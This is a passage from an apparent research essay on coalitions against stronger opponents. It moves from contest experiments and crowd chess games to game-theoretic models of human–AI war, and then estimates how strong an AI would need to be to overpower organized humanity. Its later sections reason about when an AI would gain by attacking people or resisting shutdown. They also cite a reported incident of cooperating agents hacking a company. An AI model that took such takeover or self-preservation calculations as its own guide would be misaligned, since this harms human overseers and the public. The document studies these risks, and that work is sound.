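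Most of the extra fights came from those offered 30%, and fighting left them worse off on average. Their share was worth 135 tokens. Former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each on fighting, so someone with an even chance of winning 450 could expect to gain only 60, less than half of what they had been offered. Allies seem to have expected these fights, since each spent roughly 54 tokens against the outsider when the split was equal and about 17 fewer when it was unequal.

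Promising to split did not make allies less likely to fight each other. In one version each ally had to announce beforehand whether he intended to split or fight, and 89% announced a split. Winning pairs then fought 25% of the time, about as often as pairs who had announced nothing. A player was more likely to start a fight if he had done more than his partner to win the first fight. Free riding therefore harms a coalition in a second way that most contest models leave out, because an ally who holds back makes the coalition less stable as well as less likely to win.

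In these experiments the researchers decided who was in an alliance. Herbst, Konrad and Morath let their 231 subjects choose in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2013; journal version 2015), with the same prize of 450 tokens. In each round, two of the three players voted on whether to ally, and a coin toss settled disagreements. Either allying or fighting separately carried a fee of 5 tokens. About 63% of votes were for an alliance when fighting separately carried the fee, and 49% when allying did.

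Players who usually made the most effort preferred to stand alone, with good reason, because their partners tended to leave the work to them. Allies spent 63 tokens each in voluntary alliances and 52 in alliances that the computer imposed, but the outsider responded by spending more too. Voluntary alliances won 48.2% of the time and imposed ones 47.3%, so choosing to ally increased spending on both sides without making the alliance noticeably more successful.

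The lone player in the Munich experiments had no advantage in ability over either ally (a strength ratio of 1). The results are therefore evidence about whether people join a coalition and whether it lasts, but not about how large an advantage would make them give up.

### Three students who could punish a fourth

An experiment in Finland comes closer to a leveling coalition. In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) put 256 students into fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round one student, the proposer, divided 100 points and could keep up to 70 of them. The other three could then each contribute up to 10 points to a pot. A larger pot gave the proposer a greater chance of losing everything he had kept that round.

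Players who spent points on the attempt lost them whether or not it succeeded, and they received none of the proposer's points, so nobody could gain by spending in a single round. The only possible benefit was a more generous proposer in later rounds, which would also benefit players who had spent nothing.

The researchers varied how large the pot had to be, and in one condition they ruled out collective action altogether:

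| Collective action | Kept by the proposer | Given to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 49 | 17 |
| Hard | 48 | 17 |
| Medium | 37 | 21 |
| Easy | 34 | 22 |

Students paid into the pot despite the temptation to free ride. When the threat was realistic, proposers became more generous as soon as they learned the rules, before anyone had punished them. This is an example of Hume's condition, since the three could not take the proposer's place but could make greed unprofitable. A threat that was hard to carry out had almost no effect on proposers, and students in that condition grew more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on.

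Proposers who faced no threat gave up 21 of the 70 points they could have kept. An easy threat made them give up another 15. Among these students, at least, fear of the coalition accounted for less than half of the generosity.

### Crowds against chess champions

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the opposing moves. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. For each move, four young players, including the American Irina Krush, made recommendations. Participants argued about the options on a public message board, and the move with the most votes was played. Both sides could consult chess programs, which were useful for checking tactics but still weaker than Kasparov in slow games.

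Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He later said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd did best while it followed Krush, who combined the message board's analysis with her own. Late in the game, most voters didn't see her advice on one move in time and chose a worse one. Kasparov also admitted to reading the message board. A crowd that has to deliberate in public reveals its thinking to an opponent who can keep his own private.

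Magnus Carlsen's game against the world in 2025 ended in a draw after 32 moves. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, reports that players cast 508,000 votes over six weeks, with advice from five coaches. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the website Chess.com had expected Carlsen to win easily, according to LatestLY (2025). The pieces' starting positions were random, so neither side could rely on memorized openings. Chess.com's rules forbid help from chess programs, but nobody could check whether all 143,000 players complied.

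Other champions have done better against crowds, as Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, points out:

| Champion | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, 1999 | More than 50,000 people | Kasparov won |
| Carlsen, aged 11, 2002 | Visitors to a Norwegian news site | Draw |
| Carlsen, 2014 | Norway | Carlsen won |
| Viswanathan Anand, 2024 | About 70,000 people | Anand won |
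| Carlsen, 2025 | More than 143,000 people | Draw |

Voting can make a group much better than its members by cancelling out their random mistakes, but only if more of them are right than wrong. Suppose there are two plausible moves and each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one. A majority of three voters picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters picks it 98% of the time. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 picks the better move just 2% of the time, because adding voters reinforces the mistakes they share.

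The crowd nearly made a shared mistake on move five against Carlsen. About 35% voted for a natural-looking move that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of the move they played. A team has to avoid losing blunders throughout the game. If the chance of one is 1% on each move, the team has about a 72% chance of getting through 32 moves without one, but if it is 5%, that falls to 19%. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, says the team became more organized as the game went on, looking in advance for moves that might lose it the game and agreeing on replies.

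Chess ratings allow a rough estimate of what the numbers were worth. A player who is D points ahead of an opponent should score this fraction of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If a lead of 400 points counts as a strength ratio of 10, the Elo formula is the ratio form of the contest success function with a decisiveness of 1. Carlsen's rating was about 2,840. If a typical participant's was 1,500, he was about 2,200 times as strong as each of them, and a numbers exponent of only 0.65 would be enough for 143,000 players to match him.

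Even that probably gives the crowd too much credit. The coaches included a grandmaster, and a player rated 2,600 would be a quarter as strong as Carlsen and score 20% against him without help. A single draw could have come from good coaching, careful play and a little luck, even if most of the 143,000 added nothing. However, a crowd with a few experts mainly needs to recognize good moves, which is a different skill from finding them.

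### Five professionals against AlphaGo

In May 2017 five Chinese professionals, all winners of major international titles, played one game of Go as a team against AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind. They discussed each position together and agreed on a move, without help from a computer. They resigned after 254 moves. In the same week AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none.

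The five players could check one another's calculations through discussion, but they had learned much the same ideas about good play, and AlphaGo often won with moves that those ideas ruled out. A sixth colleague would probably not have helped in positions that all five misjudged in the same way.

One defeat is still weak evidence about how well the team pooled its skill, because the gap in strength was large. A few months earlier, a version of AlphaGo had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. A program with less than a 95% chance of winning each game would have had under a 5% chance of such a run, so AlphaGo was probably at least 19 times as strong as a single professional. Five players whose strengths added up would then have won at most about 21% of the time, so the team would have been likely to lose even if it had pooled its skill that well.

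### What a board game leaves out

A drawn game like these overstates what the same people could do against a stronger opponent in a real conflict, because the format makes several things easy for the coalition. Voting is easy and nobody gets hurt, so getting people to join is hardly a problem. The members have no spoils to fight over afterwards. The champion cannot bribe voters, frighten them or deal with them one at a time, and has to wait a day while they decide.

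The rules also take away the main advantage of numbers. A team of any size gets one move per turn and the same pieces as its opponent, so its members cannot all strike at once as they would under the square law. They also cannot surround the champion, cut off his electricity or refuse to play. A lost game can therefore understate what a coalition could do where its members can act in parallel and bring more resources than their opponent.

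### Starting a piece down

Handicap matches relax one of these restrictions by giving the weaker side more resources. The handicap at which the two sides score equally is a measure of the gap in skill between them.

Volunteers have trained versions of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to play without a knight, a rook or a queen, and anyone can play against them on the website Lichess. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. This works poorly when the engine starts a piece down, because every move then looks losing. The special versions learned to avoid exchanges and keep positions complicated, since people make more mistakes in complicated positions.

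Hikaru Nakamura, rated about 2,800, lost most of his blitz games against the version of the chess engine Leela that starts without a knight. Without a queen, Leela still beats most club players at blitz, including those rated around 1,500, but grandmasters rated 2,500 or more usually beat it. The version without a rook falls between the two in strength.

The break-even point depends heavily on the conditions. In 2020 grandmaster David Smerdon, rated about 2,500, started each game a knight ahead and beat the engine Komodo 5–1. He had more time per move than in blitz, and Komodo lacked Leela's special training for playing from behind. Handicap-based estimates of the gap between people and AI have to account for both time and training.

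The rating formula shows how much skill a head start can cancel. Suppose an engine is rated 3,600 in even games, but breaks even with players rated 2,800 when it gives up a knight and with players rated 2,000 when it gives up a queen. The knight would then offset a strength ratio of 100, and the queen a ratio of 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because engines get their ratings mostly from playing each other and people almost never beat them in even games.

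A modest amount of extra material can therefore make up for a very large gap in skill, which is encouraging for a coalition with more resources than its opponent. But the weaker side has to know how to use its advantage. A grandmaster with an extra queen exchanges pieces until the opponent has too few left to recover, while a beginner soon loses the queen.

### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Forecasting real events is less artificial than chess because it has no fixed set of moves. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points.

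Both sides pooled their forecasts, so the comparison shows that AI systems can also form teams, but not how ten people would do against one bot. Ten bots may gain less from pooling than ten people if many of the bots run on the same few models and so make the same mistakes.

The bots' improvement over one year also matters for measuring a threshold. Kasparov was about as strong at the end of his four-month game as at the beginning, but a coalition that judged the bots by their results in the spring of 2025 would have badly underestimated them a year later.

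## Formal models of conflict between humans and AI

Only a few formal models cover conflict between humans and AI. One is about whether the weaker side will unite, but that side's opponent is a group of people. The others are about whether humanity, treated as a single player, and an AI could avoid fighting.

### Two movements and a chain of battles

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict over jobs. One movement wants to limit AI to uses that help workers instead of replacing them. The other, which includes AI companies and their backers, wants no such limits. Each movement may be split into parts. Artists already losing work to AI might be one part of the first movement, and lawyers who may lose work later another.

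The first movement, here called the coalition, has m parts. Its opponent has n parts, and s is the opponent's total strength divided by the coalition's. Strength includes money, people, public support and morale. The movements fight one battle at a time, part against part, and each battle moves the front one step towards the loser's side. The coalition wins if the front advances n steps from where it started, and loses if it falls back m steps.

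Each part has an equal share of its movement's strength, and its chance of winning a battle is proportional to that share. This is the ratio form of the contest success function with a decisiveness of 1. The odds against the coalition in each battle are therefore:

x = s × m / n

Its chance of winning the whole conflict is:

q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n))

When x is exactly 1, the chance is m/(m + n). The formula gives these chances of winning:

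| Parts in the coalition | Undivided opponent, s = 1 | Undivided opponent, s = 4 | Opponent in ten parts, s = 1 | Opponent in ten parts, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 43% | 12% | 96% | 39% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 97% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.5% | 50% | 0.0001% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity gives the coalition its best chance once the opponent is strong enough. This happens when s is above 0.5 against an undivided opponent, and above about 2.5 against an opponent in ten parts. When x is large, the formula is close to (n/(sm))^n. Splitting the coalition into twice as many parts then halves its chance against an undivided opponent, and cuts it about a thousandfold against an opponent in ten parts. Unity is also best against a strong enough opponent for other values of decisiveness, and when either attackers or defenders have an advantage.

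Against a weaker opponent, the coalition can do better by splitting up, because a movement in several parts can survive a single defeat and a united one can't. This seems to be a quirk of how the model counts defeats, since real movements don't usually become easier to destroy by uniting.

In Skaperdas's model, an alliance gains nothing when decisiveness is 1, but here it does gain, because divided parts have to fight one after another. The same happened in the combat models when a strong individual met a coalition in separate groups.

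### Who will pay for unity

Uniting costs each member c straight away. If the coalition wins, each member gets a benefit of b in every later period. Members may value a future benefit less than an immediate one. If a benefit one period away is worth a fraction δ of the same benefit today, a member agrees to unite when:

(increase in q) × b × δ / (1 − δ) > c

Suppose two parts consider merging against an undivided opponent with twice their combined strength. Merging raises their chance of winning from 24% to 33%. A member who values next year's benefit at 95% of today's would give up as much as 1.8 years' worth of benefits for that increase, while one who values it at 60% would give up less than two months' worth.

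Short-sightedness is one of five attitudes that Park and Tegmark blame for disunity. Members may also underestimate the harm they would suffer from losing, or even expect to profit from it. Defeatists overestimate the opponent's strength and think uniting would be useless, while complacent members underestimate it and think uniting is unnecessary.

In the two-part example, merging reduces the chance of winning when s is below 0.5. The gain in that chance peaks at about 9.5 percentage points when s is 1.9, then falls to 4 points when s is 10 and half a point when s is 100. If uniting has a downside equal to 2% of the value of victory, members will unite only if they believe s is between about 0.6 and 23. The upper limit is a joining threshold, and it corresponds to a strength ratio of about 46 because each member has half of the coalition's strength.

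Warnings about a strong opponent can therefore help a coalition form by making complacent people more willing to join, but if they make the opponent seem too strong, people give up and the coalition may not form. Giving up on trying to unite is sometimes right, as it would be for members in this example if the opponent really were 30 times as strong as the coalition.

Two assumptions make uniting easier than in most of the earlier models. Any member can veto the merger, so, unlike the fifth hunter, nobody can stay out while the others unite. And all members get the full benefit of victory, so they have no spoils to fight over afterwards.

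Park and Tegmark support their argument with cases in which a divided side lost. In one, the North African campaign of the Second World War, 36,000 British-led troops defeated about 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to support each other. Such cases illustrate how disunity can weaken a side, but they can't test the formula or its thresholds.

The main limit on applying the model to AI is that the opponent consists of people. Workers can sue companies, strike against them or vote for laws that restrict them. Better AI might raise s by making the companies richer, but in the model the AI does not act for itself.

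### Humans and AI as two players

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models the AI as a party to the conflict, with goals that differ from people's and the ability to anticipate what they will do. Under current law an AI is property, so its owner may shut it down or retrain it, and the state will back the owner. Either action would stop the AI from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to disable humans before they disable it. Humans can foresee this, so they also have a reason to act first.

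Salib and Goldstein give each side two options, to attack or to leave the other alone. An attack means an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual attack is the only equilibrium even though mutual peace would give each side three times as much.

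The result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. The payoffs assume that a successful attacker gains a lot, that fighting destroys resources, and that striking is better than waiting to be struck. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, peace would also be an equilibrium. If mutual attack left both sides with less than nothing, the best response to an attack would be to give way. Salib and Goldstein mention these other kinds of game, but choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model shows how conflict could arise, but is little help in estimating how likely it is.

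They also assume that the AI has "moderate power", meaning that it has some chance of winning a conflict with humans but runs a real risk by fighting. This range is wide and centred roughly on human ability. Humans can reliably control an AI below it, while an AI above it could reliably overpower them. The model does not specify how capable an AI would have to be to reach or leave this range.

Treating humanity as one player also leaves out the question of who would join the fight. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gains by shutting down an AI that doesn't serve the company's interests, while everyone else may share the risk of retaliation. One company could therefore start a conflict that most people would rather avoid, much as one member of a junta could force the others to take sides.

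In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) uses a related model to calculate when an AI would gain by seizing control to avoid being shut down. The model assumes that a takeover attempt always succeeds.

### Trade as a reason not to attack

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce many small deals like this, each of which would leave both sides better off. They could not enforce a promise by either side not to destroy the other, because there might be no courts left if the promise were broken.

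Suppose each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking, and trade can continue, so peace is an equilibrium.

This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to a party today than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. That may be realistic if there are thousands of trades a year, but the gains from trade still have to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

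The trade must also have no known end. If both sides knew when human work would become worthless to the AI, each would want to attack just before then. Each would expect this of the other, and so would want to attack earlier still.

Even when trade has no known end, mutual attack is still an equilibrium alongside peace, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. The more valuable trade is, the less trust peace requires. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would also help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

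They are more doubtful about giving AIs only a right not to be deleted. Humans would still exploit the AI, but would have to treat it well enough that it preferred obeying to fighting. With the payoffs above, the AI must get more than 1,000 from obeying, and humans must get more than 3,000 from exploiting it. The total of 5,000 can be divided to satisfy both, but a total of 3,999 could not, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw such a right, because they gain less from it than from a contract.

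Trade can continue even if an AI is better than people at everything. If its time is scarce, it may gain by leaving less valuable work to people. It loses this reason to trade if it has all the computing power it can use, or if people consume energy that is worth more to it than their work. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with nothing to gain from trade, and little to lose from a war, would do better to attack.

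Trade would give a strong party a reason for restraint that Hume's argument about resentment left out, since destroying the weak would end its gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein also suggest ways to preserve the reason Hume did give. For example, humans could prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if they were about to lose. The system could deter a takeover without being able to defeat the AI, as long as the AI stood to lose more than it gained, but it would have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it.

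Rights could also make an AI more dangerous. It might use its earnings to buy weapons, influence or computing power until it no longer needed humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely, and penalize violations heavily. They conclude that rights would probably reduce the danger overall, because without them an AI of moderate power would almost certainly end up in conflict with humans. But that near-certainty depends on the payoffs in their model. If peace is likely even without rights, granting them could increase the danger by giving an AI the means to grow stronger.

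### Why a bargain may fail

War destroys resources, so there should usually be a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a bargaining model developed by the political scientist James Fearon to examine why humans and AIs might fail to agree on one.

Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each can expect to get 40% of the resources by fighting, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40%. If they disagree about their chances, there may be no division that both prefer to war. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it will want at least 56% of the resources. If humans think they have a 60% chance, they will want at least 48%. These demands add up to 104%, so no division can satisfy both. With the same 20% loss from war, this happens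 whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. A score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and humans and AIs have no earlier war to learn from. The two sides might analyse the same evidence differently. Humans might assume that AIs will always obey, and so see no need to bargain. Either side might also bluff, which is easier when its strength is hard to measure.

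A bargain can fail even when both sides agree about the odds, because the balance of power may change. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on. The two sides are dividing the resources of this year and the next ten, and a war in any year destroys 20% of what remains. By fighting now, humans can expect to get, on average, about 6.2 years' worth of all resources.

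Both sides would do better than by fighting if humans received 70% of the resources every year. But once the AI was stronger, it could expect 64% from a war and would no longer accept 30%. Even if it gave humans everything this year, they could count on at most 36% in each of the next ten years, for a total of 4.6 years' worth of resources. They would therefore do better to fight now, and the AI might strike first if it foresaw this. Peace fails, even though neither side has misjudged anything, because the AI cannot commit to giving humans 70% once it is stronger.

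Goldstein expects AI to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and to speed up its own development. Sudden changes in power are especially dangerous because they leave less room to adjust the terms of a bargain. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. For example, an AI that agreed to let humans install an off-switch would be weaker in the next negotiation.

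A war between humans and AI might also be harder to limit than a war between states. Countries often avoid total war by respecting boundaries that both sides recognize, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits work partly because each side can retaliate in kind. An AI might have no cities or civilians for humans to retaliate against, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests remedies including limits on how fast AI improves and a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica.

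In Goldstein's model, whether war breaks out does not depend on which side is stronger. A coalition strong enough to win may be especially likely to fight if it expects to lose that advantage soon.

### Who would ally with whom

In these models, who is on each side is fixed in advance. But if there are many AIs, they might compete with each other instead of uniting against people.

One argument for expecting competition is that power is usually spread out. A single country rarely holds most of the world's power, and a single company rarely earns most of the world's revenue. Different companies would train different AIs, and even copies of one system might develop different goals. If AIs became better at coordinating only gradually, people would have time to notice and respond. An AI that could win a war might still prefer to trade, because war is wasteful and risky.

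The opposing argument is that differences between AIs would protect people only if those differences stopped the AIs from cooperating against humans. AIs with a common interest in overthrowing human control could cooperate despite their other disagreements. There might also be many of them, since developers can run many copies of a system once they have trained it. The outcome would then depend on the combined number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

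The first argument implicitly uses balance-of-power models and the bargaining model of war. The second treats the conflict like a Lanchester battle between two sides that have already formed. Salib and Goldstein also model all AIs as one player, reasoning that copies with the same goals might act as one if they could coordinate.

Park and Tegmark built their formula for a different conflict, but it shows how much humanity's chances can depend on whether the AIs act as one. If the AIs together were four times as strong as a united humanity, humans would win 20% of the time against AIs that acted as one and 60% of the time against AIs divided into ten parts. The formula assumes that all ten parts oppose humans. If some sided with humans, the odds would improve further.

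Those who expect AIs to unite can reasonably argue that people might not see it coming. Rebels often avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait until enough others are ready to join, so a society can go from calm to civil war quickly. Similarly, in the model where alliances grow out of shared victories, a small change could abruptly take a group from no alliances to one. If AIs behaved similarly, a lack of cooperation among them today would be weak evidence that they would not cooperate later.

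Those who expect competition can reply that AIs would face the same obstacles as any other coalition. Each might wait for others to take the risk, or fear what its allies would do after winning. Humans could also give AIs less reason to unite, for example by granting them rights that they would lose if they revolted. But Goldstein describes how AIs might overcome these obstacles without a formal government. They could pool money in digital currencies, hold online votes and use cyberattacks to punish those that refused to cooperate.

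Competition among AIs would not necessarily protect people either. If a few rival AIs controlled most resources, humans could be like the smallest state in the balance-of-power game, which was not safe when the others could reach a majority without it. Allying with one AI against another could also leave humans with a stronger partner they could not restrain. In the models of self-enforcing coalitions, the weaker party refuses to join a coalition for this reason.

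Humans might therefore try to stop AIs from forming a coalition. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of 20 faces one man with six bullets. The mob could overpower him, but may fail to if its members can't coordinate. Humans are like the man with the gun, and Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they find it hard to act together. This may conflict with another of his proposals, that AIs should reason more like humans so that both sides judge their chances in the same way. AIs that all reasoned like humans would also reason like each other, which could make it easier for them to unite.

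## How the threshold could be estimated for humans and AI

There is no accepted estimate of how strong an AI system would have to be before people could no longer check it. Neither formal models of conflict between humans and AI nor informal judgements supply one. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) worked together to hack a company. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This judgement conveys how serious the incident was, but it can't be converted into a strength ratio.

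An estimate would need the strength ratio, the numbers on each side, the numbers exponent, the decisiveness of the contest, what each member gives up by joining, and a measure of how well each side coordinates. There are no good data on any of these, but some of the gaps matter far more than others.

### The strength of one AI system

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double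 about every 3.6 months.

This does not mean that AI has become 27 times as strong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon also doesn't compare a model with an opponent. Skilled people can usually finish a 27-hour task too, so a model that succeeds half the time could be stronger or weaker than them, depending on its speed and how much harm its failures do.

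The horizons are uncertain. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the horizon at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

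There may be no single strength ratio between an AI and a person. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A conflict would also involve persuading people, planning with poor information and keeping machines running. An AI could be 1,000 times as strong as a person at one of these and weaker at another.

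A more basic objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. Tests can rank two models without showing how much better one is. A strength ratio would require both equal units and a true zero. Celsius has equal units but no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

Contest models avoid this problem by defining strength by the odds of winning. If decisiveness is 1, an AI that beats a person ten times for every loss has a strength ratio of 10. Researchers could have people and AI compete directly at defending computer networks, negotiating or running a supply chain, and estimate a separate ratio for each task. Where the AI nearly always wins, they could give the people a head start, as in the handicap chess matches.

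### Ten million people against one system

Suppose ten million people, about one in 800 of those alive, organize against a single AI system. They can match a strength ratio of about 3,200 if the numbers exponent is 1/2, ten million if it is 1, and 10^14 if it is 2.

No other quantity has a comparable effect. The next table starts from ten million people and an exponent of 1, and changes one quantity at a time:

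| Quantity changed | Range | Strength ratio the AI needs | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers exponent | 1/2 to 2 | 3,200 to 10^14 for even odds | 32 billion |
| Organized people | 1 million to 100 million | 1 million to 100 million for even odds | 100 |
| Share who actually take part | 10% to 100% | 1 million to 10 million for even odds | 10 |
| Decisiveness | 3 to 1 | 21 million to 90 million for a 90% chance | 4.3 |

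The exponent matters so much because the group is so large. Raising the exponent by 0.1 raises the threshold by 26% for ten people, but makes it five times as high for ten million. The air campaigns gave exponents between 0.8 and 1.3, which for ten million people means a threshold anywhere between 400,000 and 1.3 billion.

An exponent measured in small fights could also be badly wrong for a group this large. In the combat model with crowding, the exponent for ten attackers was about 1.38. Applying that exponent to ten million people would give a threshold of 4.4 billion, about 150 times the 30 million calculated directly from the model.

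Researchers could at least test whether the exponent falls as teams get larger by finding the strength of AI system against which teams of different sizes break even. Suppose one person breaks even with a system of equal rating, ten people with one rated 300 points above each of them, and 100 people with one rated 500 points above. On the scale used for chess, those leads are strength ratios of 5.6 and 18. The exponent would be 0.75 between one person and ten, but only 0.5 between ten and 100. For ten million people, the threshold would be about 180,000 if the exponent stayed at 0.75 throughout, but 5,600 if it fell to 0.5 after the first ten people and stayed there.

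The task would affect the result as much as the size of the team. Adding people helps little when they vote on a single chess move, but people inspecting thousands of buildings can divide the work almost perfectly. A real conflict would include both kinds of task, in unknown proportions.

The number of people is easier to estimate, though staff lists and army sizes would overstate it because only people who would act together count.

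### When the AI side has numbers too

If M copies of an AI system face N people, the strength each copy needs for even odds becomes:

R = (N / M)^e

The maximum size of M depends on how much computing power is available and how much each copy uses. In 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a single test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. These transcripts come from separate runs, most of them probably short, so the total does not show how many copies were running at the same time.

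The computation used to train a language model gives a rough estimate of how many copies of it could run. Language models read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. The computation used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 90 trillion more. A copy working day and night at 50 tokens a second would produce about 1.6 billion a year, so about 57,000 copies could run for a year. Each would work more than four times as many hours as a person with a full-time job.

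Older projections for a future human-level system arrive at several hundred million copies, because they assume that training it would take vastly more computing power than running it. Companies can also buy more chips after training ends, or find ways to make each copy cheaper to run. For ten million organized people, the threshold for each copy would be:

| Copies of the AI | e = 1/2 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
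|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 10 million | 10^14 |
| 57,000 | 13 | 175 | 31,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 million | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

A high exponent favors people only while they outnumber the AI copies. With 300 million copies and an exponent of 2, each copy would need only about a thousandth of a person's strength to match the coalition. The square law is therefore alarming if AI systems are expected to act together, even though it is the most reassuring of these laws for a coalition facing one opponent.

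The formula assumes that both sides gain equally from numbers. Copies can quickly pass on what they learn, which might give them a higher exponent than people, but they may also share blind spots, which would lower it. If ten million people with an exponent of 0.8 faced ten million copies with an exponent of 1, each copy would need only about 4% of a person's strength to match them. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that agents working together pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. That rules out an exponent of zero in this case but does not give a value.

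### When each side would take the risk

Decisiveness (d) determines how far above the winning threshold an AI would have to be to have a high chance of winning. For a 99% chance, it would need 99 times the threshold strength if d is 1, but only 4.6 times if d is 3. Researchers could estimate d from repeated contests by checking how quickly the stronger side's win rate rises with its advantage. Chess ratings can't be used for this because the rating formula assumes that d is 1, and no open conflict between people and AI has provided data.

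How likely an AI must be to win before it would attack also depends on what it has to lose. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to it, failure is worth nothing, and continuing to work with people is worth 80. It gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 80%, which takes four times the threshold strength when d is 1. If working with people is worth only 20, the chance needed falls to 20%, which takes a quarter of the threshold strength. An AI that expects people to shut it down soon might therefore attack even if it would probably lose.

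The risk of joining is a serious obstacle to large human coalitions. With ten million people, even odds, and both e and d equal to 1, one more member raises the chance of winning by about one in 40 million. Even if victory were worth $10 million to that person, joining would be worth about 25 cents. Hardly anyone would take a risk for that, so a coalition of this size would have to depend on law, loyalty, concern for others, or penalties for staying out.

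Joining is easier to justify if the members are governments. In a coalition of 20 equal governments, each adds about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, which may be worth a considerable expense. A realistic estimate of the joining threshold should probably treat governments and large companies as the members.

For companies, part of the cost is lost profit. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that hand decisions to AI. Each firm would bear its own loss, while everyone would share any gain in safety. Researchers could estimate the cost from what companies lose when they delay or limit a system. As in Park and Tegmark's model, people's beliefs about the danger would matter as well as its actual size.

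### How well agents and people coordinate

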